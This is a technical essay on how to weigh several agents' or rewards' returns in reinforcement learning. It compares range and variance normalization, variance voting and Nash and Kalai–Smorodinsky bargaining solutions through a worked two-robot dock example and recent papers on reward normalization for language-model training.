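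Because of the last reason, this technical convenience also provides a guarantee that requires no comparison between agents. If a joint policy achieves at least a share α of the highest possible sum of normalized returns, no other policy can give every agent at least 1/α times as much and some agent more than that. Such a policy's sum would be more than 1/α times as high, which would exceed the maximum. For example, the policy with returns (3, 1.5) has a normalized sum of 0.675, exactly half of B's 1.35, so no policy can more than double one robot's return while at least doubling the other's, though B does double both.

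This guarantee holds whatever factor multiplies each agent's returns. But whether one return is twice another depends on the zero point, which for normalized returns is the agent's worst outcome. Once E is in the set, B gives agents 1 and 2 returns of 36 and 3 above their worst outcomes, and the weaker policy gives them 33 and 1.5, so B no longer gives agent 1 twice as much as the weaker policy does.

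### Equal ranges and unequal stakes

The main objection to relative utilitarianism is that it gives an agent with almost nothing at stake the same weight as one with everything at stake. Peitler and Schlag use an example of Pearce's about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only options available and they set each child's range, one extra toy counts as much as a life, so x scores 4 and y scores 1.

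Peitler and Schlag's other rule avoids this by including possibilities in which each of the first four children dies. For these children, 1,000 toys then scores almost as high as 1,001, perhaps 0.999, so option y wins by 4.996 to 4. The improvement comes from alternatives much worse than anything on the menu, which is also how E changed the robots' ranking. In the children's case, those alternatives helped to show how little a toy matters, whereas E reflects only the size of the penalty the designer chose.

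The objection is strongest when returns share a unit. Suppose the robots again earn $2 per parcel and $6 per crate, and a third robot earns 10 cents under A and nothing otherwise. Total revenue is $30 under B and $26.10 under A. Range normalization gives the third robot a full point for its 10 cents, so A scores 2.25 and B scores 1.35. A designer who knows the returns in dollars would, by normalizing them, discard the information that shows B earns more.

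If the units are unknown, nobody can say that the third robot's stakes are trivial. Its 0.1 points might represent a tenth of a cent or the loss of the robot. Defenders of the rule can then reply that its purpose is to give agents equal influence, not to measure their stakes. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) develops a version of this reply. It matches each lottery with a gamble between the agent's best and worst outcomes that the agent likes equally well. The strength of the agent's preference between two lotteries is the difference between the matching gambles in the chance of the best outcome. The paper's impartiality axiom requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries when two agents have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Together with Harsanyi's premises, this axiom implies equal weights on normalized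 utilities, provided that the agents' preferences differ enough.

Karni and Weymark acknowledge that the measure rests on an ethical judgement. Like Robbins, they treat equal capacity for well-being as an ethical postulate, not a fact about people. They see no need to give extra weight to the interests of people who can be much happier than others, if such people exist.

This is a reasonable answer to someone who claims a greater capacity for happiness, but it doesn't address the toys example. Two people may have the same capacity for well-being across everything that could happen to them and still have very different amounts at stake in one decision. The postulate therefore supports a range wide enough to include each person's best and worst possible outcomes, as Dhillon and Mertens assume. A narrower range makes equal weights harder to defend, but a wide one makes the ranking depend on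 remote outcomes, whose returns a designer may have set without much thought. For robots with undocumented rewards, the only way to choose between these problems may be to decide openly which outcomes should count.

### Normalized scores in benchmarks

Benchmarks use similar arithmetic for a different purpose, to compare results across test scenarios. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from DeepMind, tests how trained agents perform with unfamiliar partners. The score in each scenario is the average return of the agents under test. Points in different games aren't directly comparable, so researchers rescale the averages between a low and a high reference score.

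This puts the scenarios on a common scale, but not the agents within a scenario. If the two robots' dock were such a scenario, with reference scores equal to the lowest and highest averages, A, B and C would score 1, 0.82 and 0.55 with crates, and 0.48, 0.86 and 1 with bottles. Rescaling the averages can't reverse their ranking, so which policy looks best still depends on the units of the individual rewards. This matters less when all the agents in a game earn points by the same rule, since the designer has at least given them a common unit.

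When scores are normalized across scenarios, reference scores take the place of the best and worst policies. Suppose one algorithm scores 8 and 4 in two scenarios and another scores 6 and 7, and both scenarios have reference scores of 0 and 10. The second algorithm has the higher normalized average, 0.65 against 0.6. If the low reference in the second scenario is −20 instead, perhaps because agents that act at random keep running into a penalty there, the same results give the first algorithm 0.8 and the second 0.75. The ranking reverses because each point in the second scenario now counts for a third as much.

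## Dividing each agent's reward by its spread

Range normalization depends on just two numbers per agent, its best and worst returns, so a single extreme policy can change an exchange rate. Spread normalization uses all the returns. It subtracts the agent's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which measures how far the values typically lie from the mean:

z_i(π) = (u_i(π) − μ_i) / σ_i

Here μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of agent i's returns over some set of joint policies. Changing the scale or offset of an agent's returns doesn't change z_i, so it no longer matters whether agent 2's reward counts crates or bottles. The sum z_1 + z_2 ranks policies the same way as u1 + w·u2, where the exchange rate w is σ_1/σ_2.

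Over policies D, A, B and C, agent 1's deviation is 3.84 parcels and agent 2's is 1.58 crates, so the exchange rate w is about 2.4 parcels per crate and B ranks first. Adding E, the policy under which agent 1 rams the dock, raises agent 1's deviation to 14.2 parcels but agent 2's only to 1.62 crates. As a result, w rises to about 8.8 parcels per crate and C ranks first.

| Joint policy | Returns | Normalized without E | Sum | Normalized with E | Sum |
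|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (0, 0) | −1.17, −1.26 | −2.44 | 0.17, −0.98 | −0.82 |
| A | (10, 1) | 1.43, −0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87, −0.37 | 0.50 |
| B | (6, 3) | 0.39, 0.63 | 1.02 | 0.59, 0.86 | 1.45 |
| C | (2, 4) | −0.65, 1.26 | 0.61 | 0.31, 1.48 | 1.79 |
| E | (−30, 0) | – | – | −1.94, −0.98 | −2.93 |

Training programs routinely divide rewards by their spread, usually for reasons unrelated to welfare. Whether the division amounts to a judgement about welfare depends on how the program uses the result.

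### Step sizes and welfare weights

A policy-gradient method makes an action more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. In the simplest version, dividing every advantage by 10 has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 10. So if each agent has its own network and learns only from its own reward, dividing that reward by a fixed σ_i changes the size of the agent's steps. It doesn't change how the agent ranks joint policies, and it doesn't compare the agent's rewards with another agent's. The step sizes may affect which equilibrium the agents reach, but they don't imply that one equilibrium is better than another.

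If the program instead adds up the normalized rewards and trains the agents on the total, the same division determines how much each agent's reward counts relative to the others'. Multiplying agent 2's normalized reward by 10 would then change the objective both robots are trained on.

When episodes vary in length, subtracting the mean from the reward at every step brings back the earlier problem with constants. Subtracting an estimate of the expected return when computing the advantage is safe, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action the agent chooses.

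Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced PopArt, a well-known normalization method, in 2016. They tested it on Atari games, whose scores differ by orders of magnitude. Earlier programs had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which changed the task because the agent couldn't tell a large bonus from a small one. PopArt keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns and trains the network to predict normalized returns. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer to keep the predictions the same in the original units.

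In 2021, Chao Yu and colleagues used similar value normalization in a multi-agent version of PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, also to make returns easier to predict. They tested it on cooperative games. Matteo Hessel and colleagues had already used PopArt to train a single network on 57 Atari games at once, so that games with high scores wouldn't dominate. Because the games shared a network, the normalization also affected how much each game counted in training.

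### Agents that share one reward

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) normalizes rewards separately for each agent in a team of language models. In one of its tasks, a verifier decides whether a question needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the response. The whole team receives one reward based on the final outcome.

Their starting point is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which runs the team several times on the same question. If run i earns reward R_i, every step in it gets the advantage

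(R_i − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and deviation of the rewards in the group. But some agents act more often than others. Let μ_k and σ_k be the mean and deviation of the reward over only those steps where agent k acts, so that a run with three searches counts three times for the search agent. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of agent k's gradient is

E‖g_k‖² = E‖s_k‖² · (σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ² + Δ_k.

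The vector s_k is the direction in which agent k's network must change to make the agent's action more likely. The term Δ_k corrects for any correlation between the reward and the size of s_k, and is reportedly often small in practice. The fraction in the middle grows when the agent tends to act in runs that are unusually good or bad.

Suppose seven of eight runs succeed, so μ is 0.875 and σ² is about 0.109. The search agent acts three times in the failed run, once in one successful run and never in the others. Then μ_k is 0.25, σ_k² is about 0.188, and the fraction is about 5.3. The fraction is 1 for an agent that acts once in every run. Dr. MAS replaces μ and σ with μ_k and σ_k, which makes the fraction 1 for every agent and removes this source of sudden large updates.

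Feng and colleagues report that accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts per question, was 5.6% higher with Dr. MAS than with GRPO on mathematics and 15.2% higher on search, in relative terms. The absolute gains were about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the search gain comes from one of four set-ups, in which each agent had its own 7-billion-parameter network. In that set-up, the agents trained with GRPO stopped calling the search agent and scored 28.0%, while those trained with Dr. MAS scored 43.8%. The gains in the other three set-ups were between 1.1 and 2.4 points.

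They also tested the two parts of the normalization separately in the set-up where GRPO had failed. Either change alone prevented most of the damage. Using each agent's own mean with the common deviation gave 39.1%, and using its own deviation with the common mean gave 42.9%.

The agents share one reward, so none of this involves weighing one agent against another. A better score shows that the team learned its task better, but it isn't evidence that dividing rewards by their spread weighs conflicting interests fairly.

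The distinction is less clear when several roles share one network. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) also gave every role the same outcome reward and normalized it by role. With a shared network, roles that wrote short outputs could still receive more than an even share of the gradient, because the program averaged each output's loss over its own length. The roles that had to solve the problems learned slowly. Zeng and colleagues call each role's share "a hidden hyperparameter", and changing the shares made the shared network learn as fast as separate ones. This was still a training problem because all the roles had the same reward. If their rewards had differed, the shares would also have influenced which roles' rewards the network was trained to favor.

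### Several rewards for one model

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) train one language model with several rewards, such as one for correct answers and one for the required format. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, divides each reward by its spread before adding the rewards together. These rewards don't represent the welfare of separate agents, but adding them still requires an exchange rate, just as adding several agents' normalized returns does.

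The usual method adds the rewards first and then applies GRPO. Suppose the model writes two responses and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one point, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO turns them into advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response earns both points, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71, because the deviation has doubled too. (These figures use the sample deviation, which divides by n − 1.)

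GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. A response that wins on one reward and ties on the other gets 0.71, and a response that wins on both gets 1.41. Liu and colleagues argue that this is better because satisfying two goals should produce a stronger signal than satisfying one.

Normalizing the rewards separately also discards the size of differences. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, correctness ranges from −3 to 3 and format is 0 or 1. Suppose one response scores 3 for correctness and 0 for format, and another scores −3 and 1. The summed rewards favour the correct response, 3 to −2. With only these two responses in the group, GDPO gives both an advantage of 0, so one point of format offsets six points of correctness. Range normalization produces a similar tie between two robots that disagree about two policies. Larger groups, such as the four responses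 per question used for this task, give less extreme results, but how much correctness a point of format offsets still depends on which responses are in the group. A final step rescales all the combined advantages together, which doesn't change this trade-off.

The experiments mostly favour GDPO. Over five training runs on tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of its responses in the correct format was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. The gains were smaller for a model twice as large. GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format.

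In mathematics, Liu and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for keeping responses to at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). On problems from the AIME competition, their smallest model answered 29.4% correctly with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and fewer of its responses exceeded the limit with GDPO. The two larger models also did better on AIME with GDPO, but GRPO was slightly more accurate on some of the other tests, so GDPO's advantage isn't as consistent as Liu and colleagues claim.

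Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, found a smaller difference on science questions. GDPO scored 3.5 points higher overall than GRPO applied to summed rewards for one model, 0.1 points higher for another and 0.7 points lower for a third. They propose a competing method, but they accurately describe GDPO as "a form of implicit reward weighting".

Dividing by the spread weights rewards implicitly, but these weights may still be better than the ones that raw rewards happen to produce. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, reward a model for giving answers that agree with its other attempts and for being confident. The agreement reward lies between 0 and 1, while the scale of the confidence reward depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. When they added the rewards before normalizing, confidence dominated the gradient by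 a factor of about ten. They therefore normalized each reward before adding them and gave both a weight of 0.5. This removed the effect of the difference in scale, but they still had to choose the weights.

### Why explicit weights may not work

A designer who cares more about correctness than length can multiply the normalized rewards by explicit weights before adding them. Liu and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong responses on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

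They argue that the model learned to keep responses short first, even when the length reward had a lower weight, because this is much easier than solving a competition problem. They then changed the reward so that a short response earned the length point only if it was also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under this rule, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of overlong responses, as the designer would expect.

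The deviation can also work against the designer's weights. If a response earns a binary reward with probability p, the deviation is

√(p(1 − p)).

The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is 0.5 at a success rate of 0.5 and about 0.1 at 0.99, so dividing by it makes each point of the reward count five times as much at the higher rate. Suppose the model keeps within the length limit 99% of the time and answers half the questions correctly. With weights of 0.25 for length and 1 for correctness, a point of length counts for 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 and a point of correctness for 1/0.5 = 2. Correctness then counts for less than length, although the designer meant it to count four times as much.

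This calculation uses standard deviations over a large sample. GDPO calculates them within each group of responses to the same question, which limits the effect. If one response in a group of 16 fails, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the reward counts about twice as much as when half fail. If none fails, the reward gives no signal for that question. Changes in the deviations can't fully explain the experiment either, because lowering the length weight also had little effect under GRPO, which doesn't normalize the rewards separately.

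Even with a single reward, dividing by the spread can cause a similar problem across questions. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question, so a point counts for more on questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Liu and colleagues mention two systems that leave out the division to reduce a bias linked to question difficulty.

With several agents, the deviation may reflect mostly luck. Suppose the robots follow B, and agent 1 delivers 5, 6 or 7 parcels with equal probability while agent 2 packs 0, 3 or 6 crates. Their average returns are still 6 and 3, but the deviations over many shifts are 0.82 and 2.45, so w is 1/3 and A ranks first. Now suppose the robots follow A, and agent 1 delivers 7, 10 or 13 parcels while agent 2 packs 0, 1 or 2 crates. The deviations are then 2.45 and 0.82, so w is 3 and B ranks first. A program that always used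 the latest deviations would switch between A and B forever. A designer who wants σ_i to reflect what an agent stands to gain or lose should calculate it from average returns under different policies, as in the table at the start of this section.

### The case for equal variance

The main philosophical defence of spread normalization comes from work on moral uncertainty, where someone must act without knowing which moral theory is correct. One proposal is to choose the option with the highest expected value, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true. This requires a common scale for the theories, just as a sum of returns requires one for agents. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue that the best way to set this scale is to give every theory the same variance (the square of the standard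 deviation). They intend their arguments to apply to comparisons between people as well.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply a principle of equal say, under which equally likely theories should have equal influence over decisions. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli had doubted that range normalization was any less arbitrary than the alternatives, since one could just as well equalize the distance from the worst option to the mean, or from the mean to the best. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that each of these two alternatives treats a theory and its mirror image differently. Suppose one theory gives nine options a value of 1 and one option a value of 0, and another reverses these values. The distance from the mean to the best option is 0.1 for the first theory and 0.9 for the second. Equalizing that distance would give the first theory nine times the weight, although both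 divide the options equally sharply.

Range normalization treats mirror images alike, but it favours theories that sort options into two extreme groups. Suppose one theory values half of 100 options at 0 and the other half at 1, while a second values 98 options at 0.5, one at 0 and one at 1. Both have a range of 1, but two options usually have the same value under the second theory, while under the first they differ by the full range about half the time. The theories' standard deviations are about 0.07 for the second and 0.5 for the first, so equalizing variance gives a difference of a given size about seven times as much weight in the second theory as in the first.

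Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. When a murderer comes to her door, she could save her family by lying. Under range normalization, a lie is as bad for the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are for the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth, which they find unacceptable.

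They also consider two other measures of spread: the average distance from the median option and the average difference between two options. They formalize equal say in two ways. Under reasonable further assumptions, one leads to variance, range or distance from the median, and the other leads to variance or the average difference. They tentatively prefer variance because it is the only measure that appears in both. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked with them on the problem, describes the search for a clearly best normalization as having failed "in a certain sense".

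For the robots, the choice among these six methods matters less than whether E is included:

| What the method makes equal for both robots | w without E | w with E |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 2.5 | 10 |
| Distance from mean to best | 2.75 | 5.2 |
| Distance from worst to mean | 2.25 | 17.3 |
| Standard deviation | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| Average distance from the median | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| Average difference between two policies | 2.4 | 7.8 |

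Every method selects B when E is excluded and C when E is included. The choice of spread measure may therefore matter less than whether E is included.

Giving agents equal say is also a different aim from measuring welfare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They suggest that normalization may still help to prevent one extreme theory from dominating, or to reach a decision when no real comparison exists. They also raise the objection to equal say that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. This objection could also apply to two robots with no interests of their own. If each robot represents an owner, equal say is easier to justify, though the earlier objection about unequal stakes still applies.

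### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turn this idea into a training method. An agent gives each moral theory i a credence C_i, its degree of belief in that theory. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total future value that theory i expects after action a in state s. The agent chooses the action that maximizes

Σ_i C_i · (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i,

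where μ_i(s) is the mean of Q_i over the available actions. The variance σ_i² is the average squared distance from that mean, taken over the actions and then over the states the agent encounters. (A small constant prevents division by zero.)

One way to justify this formula is to set the same limit on the sum of each theory's squared votes. The votes must be proportional to the theory's preferences, with the form (Q_i − β)/α. Setting β to the mean minimizes the sum for any given α, and setting α to the standard deviation, up to a common factor, then brings the sum up to the limit. Ecoffet and Lehman prove a version of this, assuming for simplicity that the sequence of states is fixed.

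They test the method on trolley problems, in which a trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory gives diverting a value of −1 and doing nothing a value of −X. The deontological theory, which penalizes causing harm, gives diverting −1 and doing nothing 0. During training, X varies between 1 and 10.

A simplified version with one decision shows how the variance determines the relative weight of the two theories. The utilitarian difference between the actions is X − 1, and its deviation, averaged over the possible values of X, is about 2.6. The deontological difference is always 1, with a deviation of 0.5. If the agent gives both theories equal credence, it diverts the trolley when (X − 1)/2.6 exceeds 1/0.5, or when X is above about 6.2. The agent must average over different values of X because the two theories would always tie if it normalized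 each decision separately, however many people were on the track.

Ecoffet and Lehman then add a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one. Neither theory would choose it, but in the simplified version it raises the deviations to about 140 and 4.5, so the agent diverts the trolley only when X exceeds about 32, which never happens. In their experiments, too, adding the action often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. They note that one could remove doomsday because both theories reject it, but that it isn't obvious how to extend this fix to more complicated cases.

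The deviations also depend on the agent's policy, which determines the states the agent encounters and what follows each action. The policy in turn depends on the deviations. The deviations stabilized in the experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman also construct a task in which they can't.

### Which policies count, and how often

A designer must decide which joint policies are in the set to calculate either a range or a deviation, but a deviation also depends on how much each policy counts. Suppose the designer trains C, agent 2's favourite, ten times from different random starts and includes all ten nearly identical results. No robot's best or worst return changes, so range normalization still gives w = 2.5. But the deviations fall to about 2.42 and 1.27, which lowers w to 1.9 and puts A, agent 1's favourite, first.

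The same dependence can make spread normalization more robust than range normalization. If E is one policy among 101, and the other 100 are divided equally among D, A, B and C, then w is about 3.2 and B still wins. Range normalization would give w = 10 regardless of the number of ordinary policies. But the protection is limited, since raising the penalty for ramming the dock from 30 points to 300 would increase w to about 19 and make C win.

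Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that their method needs a measure over all possible options. They reject normalizing each decision separately, using only the options available at the time, because it can lead someone to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. This happens, for example, when three agents with equal weights rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. With only two options available, normalization gives every agent a difference of the same size between them, so the sum just counts votes, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by two votes to one. Normalizing each decision separately also prevents any decision from having higher stakes for one agent than for another.

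Their alternative is to normalize once across all the decisions a person might face, weighting each option by the person's fundamental prior, which is how likely the person would have thought each option was before learning anything about the world. The normalization then doesn't change as the person learns more. They admit this would be hard to apply, but they are proposing a standard for what is right rather than a practical procedure.

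For two robots, a designer has to supply such a prior. The distribution could come from random behaviour, from the policies visited in training or from a list of plausible ways to run the dock, and each choice may give a different w. The designer can choose the list before training and keep the deviations fixed. Ecoffet and Lehman show that variance voting with fixed deviations is equivalent to training on a weighted sum of rewards, with weights C_i/σ_i. The designer could therefore calculate the resulting exchange rate, about 2.4 parcels per crate for D, A, B and C, and check whether it seems reasonable before using it.

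## Nash welfare and the zero point it needs

Range and spread normalization both use a chosen set of policies to calculate an exchange rate between agents' returns, then add up the converted returns. Nash welfare doesn't need an exchange rate. It multiplies the agents' gains over a default outcome, so changing one agent's units scales every policy's product by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the designer has to choose the default outcome, and this choice can change which policy wins, just as a change of units can under a sum.

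### Why separate scales cancel

Let d_i be agent i's return under the default outcome and g_i = u_i − d_i its gain. Nash welfare is the product g_1 · … · g_N. Suppose the designer gives each agent its own positive factor a_i and its own constant b_i, and applies the same change to the default outcome. Agent i's gain becomes

(a_i·u_i + b_i) − (a_i·d_i + b_i) = a_i·g_i,

and the product becomes (a_1 · … · a_N) · (g_1 · … · g_N). The first bracket is the same positive number for every joint policy, so the ranking stays the same. This is why B kept the highest product when the designer switched from crates to bottles.

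Under the product, one agent's gains still trade off against another's, but the rate depends on the policy. A small percentage change in one agent's gain counts as much as the same percentage change in another's. At B, where the gains are 6 parcels and 3 crates, one crate therefore counts as much as 6/3 = 2 parcels. At A it counts as much as 10 parcels, because agent 2 has so little, and at C as much as half a parcel.

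Multiplying each agent's utility by a different constant doesn't change which policy maximizes Nash welfare, but it can change which policy maximizes the sum or the minimum. Researchers often describe this invariance too weakly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, choose Nash welfare partly for its "scale invariance", by which they mean that multiplying everyone's utility by the same constant doesn't change the best policy. The sum and the minimum also have this weaker property, since both are multiplied by that constant.

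In their main example, a dispatcher assigns drivers to city zones, and every driver earns money. The only change of units that matters is then multiplying all the drivers' earnings by the same constant, which changes neither the product's ranking of assignments nor the sum's. Their better reason for using the product is that it discourages assignments that leave a driver with almost nothing.

Separate constants matter more in Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*. They consider a motorway where drivers bid for priority lanes using tokens they can't buy or sell. Each day the highest bidders use the lanes and pay in tokens, which the system redistributes. Elokda and colleagues favour Nash welfare because one driver's urgency may not be comparable with another's. If zero means never using the priority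 lanes, multiplying all of one driver's urgency values by ten doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks outcomes, but the difference between that driver's urgent and ordinary days still counts. They show that under certain conditions the bidding equilibrium maximizes Nash welfare over the long run.

Xu and colleagues multiply the drivers' expected rewards within each round, while Elokda and colleagues multiply their long-run results. Suppose two drivers take turns, one in a zone worth 1 while the other waits in a zone worth 0. The product is 0 in every round, but the product of their long-run averages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so only the long-run method counts turn-taking as fair.

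### What an offset does

The proof only holds if the default outcome moves with the returns. If the designer adds a constant to an agent's returns and keeps measuring gains from 0, the ranking can change. Adding 20 to agent 1's returns under every policy changes the products for A, B and C from 10, 18 and 8 to 30, 78 and 88, so C wins, even though it is agent 1's least favourite of the three. At B, a crate now counts for as much as 26/3, or about 8.7, parcels, because losing a few parcels is now a small percentage of agent 1's return.

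As we saw earlier, adding 5 to both agents' returns moves the choice from B to A. With this offset, if the robots can also draw lots before their shift, the best choice is A with probability 5/8 and B with probability 3/8, which scores about 91.1, compared with 90 for A alone. Without the offset, B alone scores higher than any such lottery.

The earlier expansion of the product for two agents showed that a larger common offset b brings its ranking closer to the sum's. For any number of agents, when b is much larger than the returns,

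geometric mean of (u_i + b) ≈ b + average return − (variance of returns between agents)/(2b).

Only the last term penalizes inequality, and it shrinks as b grows. With b = 100, the geometric means for A and B are about 105.4 and 104.5, almost exactly 100 plus their average returns of 5.5 and 4.5.

Large but unequal offsets can make the product behave like a sum with any other exchange rate. If agent 1's offset is three times agent 2's and both are large, a crate counts for about 3 parcels. Even a common offset makes the result depend on units again, since 5 points may mean 5 crates or 5 bottles. If agent 2's reward counts bottles, adding 5 to both returns gives products of 225, 385 and 315, so B wins instead of A.

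Negative gains cause a different error. Suppose the robots wreck each other's goods and end up with returns of −5 and −4. The product is 20, which is higher than B's 18, so a program that multiplies returns without checking their signs would choose mutual damage. The designer can exclude policies that leave any agent below the default, but that may leave nothing to choose from. The designer can instead replace negative gains with zero, which hides how large the losses are, or add an offset large enough to make every gain positive, which changes the exchange rate.

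### The axioms behind the product

John Nash proposed the product in 1950 as a solution to a bargaining problem. Two agents can reach any of a range of agreements, and if they fail to agree they get the default outcome. He assumed that they can also agree on lotteries, and required four things of the solution:

- Pareto optimality: no available agreement is better for one agent and at least as good for the other;
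- symmetry: if swapping the agents would leave the problem unchanged, they gain equally;
- invariance: changing either agent's scale or offset, including that agent's default return, doesn't change the choice;
- independence: if some agreements that weren't chosen become unavailable, the choice stays the same.

Nash proved that only the agreement with the highest product of gains meets all four axioms. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, has the same name as Arrow's axiom but concerns which policy is chosen from a smaller set, whereas Arrow's concerns how two policies rank in different tables of returns.

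The robot example illustrates the proof. Dividing agent 1's returns by 6 and agent 2's by 3 turns B into (1, 1), A into about (1.67, 0.33) and C into about (0.33, 1.33). No policy or lottery then has a total above 2. A larger problem containing every pair of nonnegative gains with a total of at most 2 is symmetric, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality its solution is (1, 1). The robots' actual options are a smaller set that still contains (1, 1), so by independence it is their solution too. By invariance, undoing the division doesn't change the choice, so the solution to the original problem is B.

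Nash's theorem selects one agreement but doesn't rank the rest. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura gave axioms for ranking all alternatives by the product of people's gains. They measured each person's gain from a fixed origin, a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone. Their axioms included versions of the Pareto condition, anonymity and continuity. They also required the ranking of two alternatives to depend only on people's preferences over gambles among those two and the origin.

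Their origin differs from a default outcome in which bargaining has merely failed. Among the robots' outcomes, the natural candidate for the origin is E, the dock-ramming policy with returns of (−30, 0). When returns are measured from E, the products for A, B and C are 40, 108 and 128, so C ranks first.

A third argument starts from Sen's framework and takes the zero as given. If all returns are positive and the ranking must not change when each agent's returns are multiplied by its own arbitrary positive factor, then only ranking by the product satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity. The proof follows the earlier one for the sum, with multiplication in place of addition. For example, dividing agent 1's returns by 3 and multiplying agent 2's by 3 turns (9, 1) and (3, 3) into (3, 3) and (1, 9). Anonymity ranks (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally, so (9, 1) must tie with (3, 3), which has the same product.

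None of these arguments determines where zero should be. Nash takes as given what happens if the agents fail to agree, Kaneko and Nakamura stipulate an origin, and the ratio-scale argument assumes that the numbers already have a meaningful zero.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected in 1975 to Nash's independence axiom because it lets an agent lose when its opportunities improve. Suppose agent 2 learns to pack 2 crates under A instead of 1. Agent 1's best return is still 10, and for any return agent 1 might get, agent 2 can now do at least as well as before. But if lotteries are allowed, the option with the highest product changes from B, where agent 2 gets 3 crates, to a lottery with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of B, where agent 2 gets only 2.25 on average.

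Their alternative gives every agent the same share of its highest possible gain, and makes that share as large as possible. Agent 1 can gain at most 10 parcels and agent 2 at most 4 crates. A lottery that chooses A with probability q and B otherwise gives expected gains of 6 + 4q and 3 − 2q, and the shares are equal when

(6 + 4q)/10 = (3 − 2q)/4,

so q = 1/6. The robots could roll a die before the shift and follow A on a six and B on anything else. Each then expects two-thirds of its best gain, or 6.67 parcels and 2.67 crates. If agent 2 learns to pack the extra crate under A, its expected return rises to 2.77.

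Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) compare the axioms that four welfare functions satisfy in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They list the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as sharing Nash's Pareto optimality, symmetry and invariance, but not its independence. They also say it is monotonic, meaning that raising the payoffs of some policy never makes any agent worse off. That claim is too strong. If agent 1's return under A rises from 10 to 12, the solution becomes 1/4 A and 3/4 B, and agent 2's expected return falls from 2.67 to 2.5. Kalai and Smorodinsky's axiom guarantees that an agent will not be worse off only when the other agent's best return stays the same.

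The solution resembles range normalization, but it uses the default outcome in place of the worst one and maximin instead of a sum. Adding E doesn't affect it because D remains the default, but adding a policy that raises one agent's best possible return can. If agent 1 could get 11 by leaving agent 2 with nothing, the probability of A would rise from 17% to 24%, even though the robots would never use the new policy.

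### Default outcomes in a Markov game

In a wage negotiation, the default outcome may be a strike. A Markov game usually doesn't specify a default, so the designer has to supply one. The table shows what the robots would do under several possible defaults, with made-up but plausible returns for each.

| Default outcome | Returns there | Product for A | Product for B | Product for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
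| No action | (0, 0) | 10 | 18 | 8 | B |
| Random policy | (−12, 0) | 22 | 54 | 56 | C |
| Selfish equilibrium | (5, 0) | 5 | 3 | Excluded | A |
| Agent 2 carries out a threat | (−15, 0) | 25 | 63 | 68 | C |
| Agent 1 carries out a threat | (0, −5) | 60 | 48 | 18 | A |
| Both carry out their threats | (−15, −5) | 150 | 168 | 153 | B |

Taking no action is an easy zero point to simulate and, for two robots at a dock, an easy one to interpret. In other environments it isn't neutral. For example, a driverless car that takes no action on a motorway crashes, and almost every way of driving looks similar when gains are measured from a crash.

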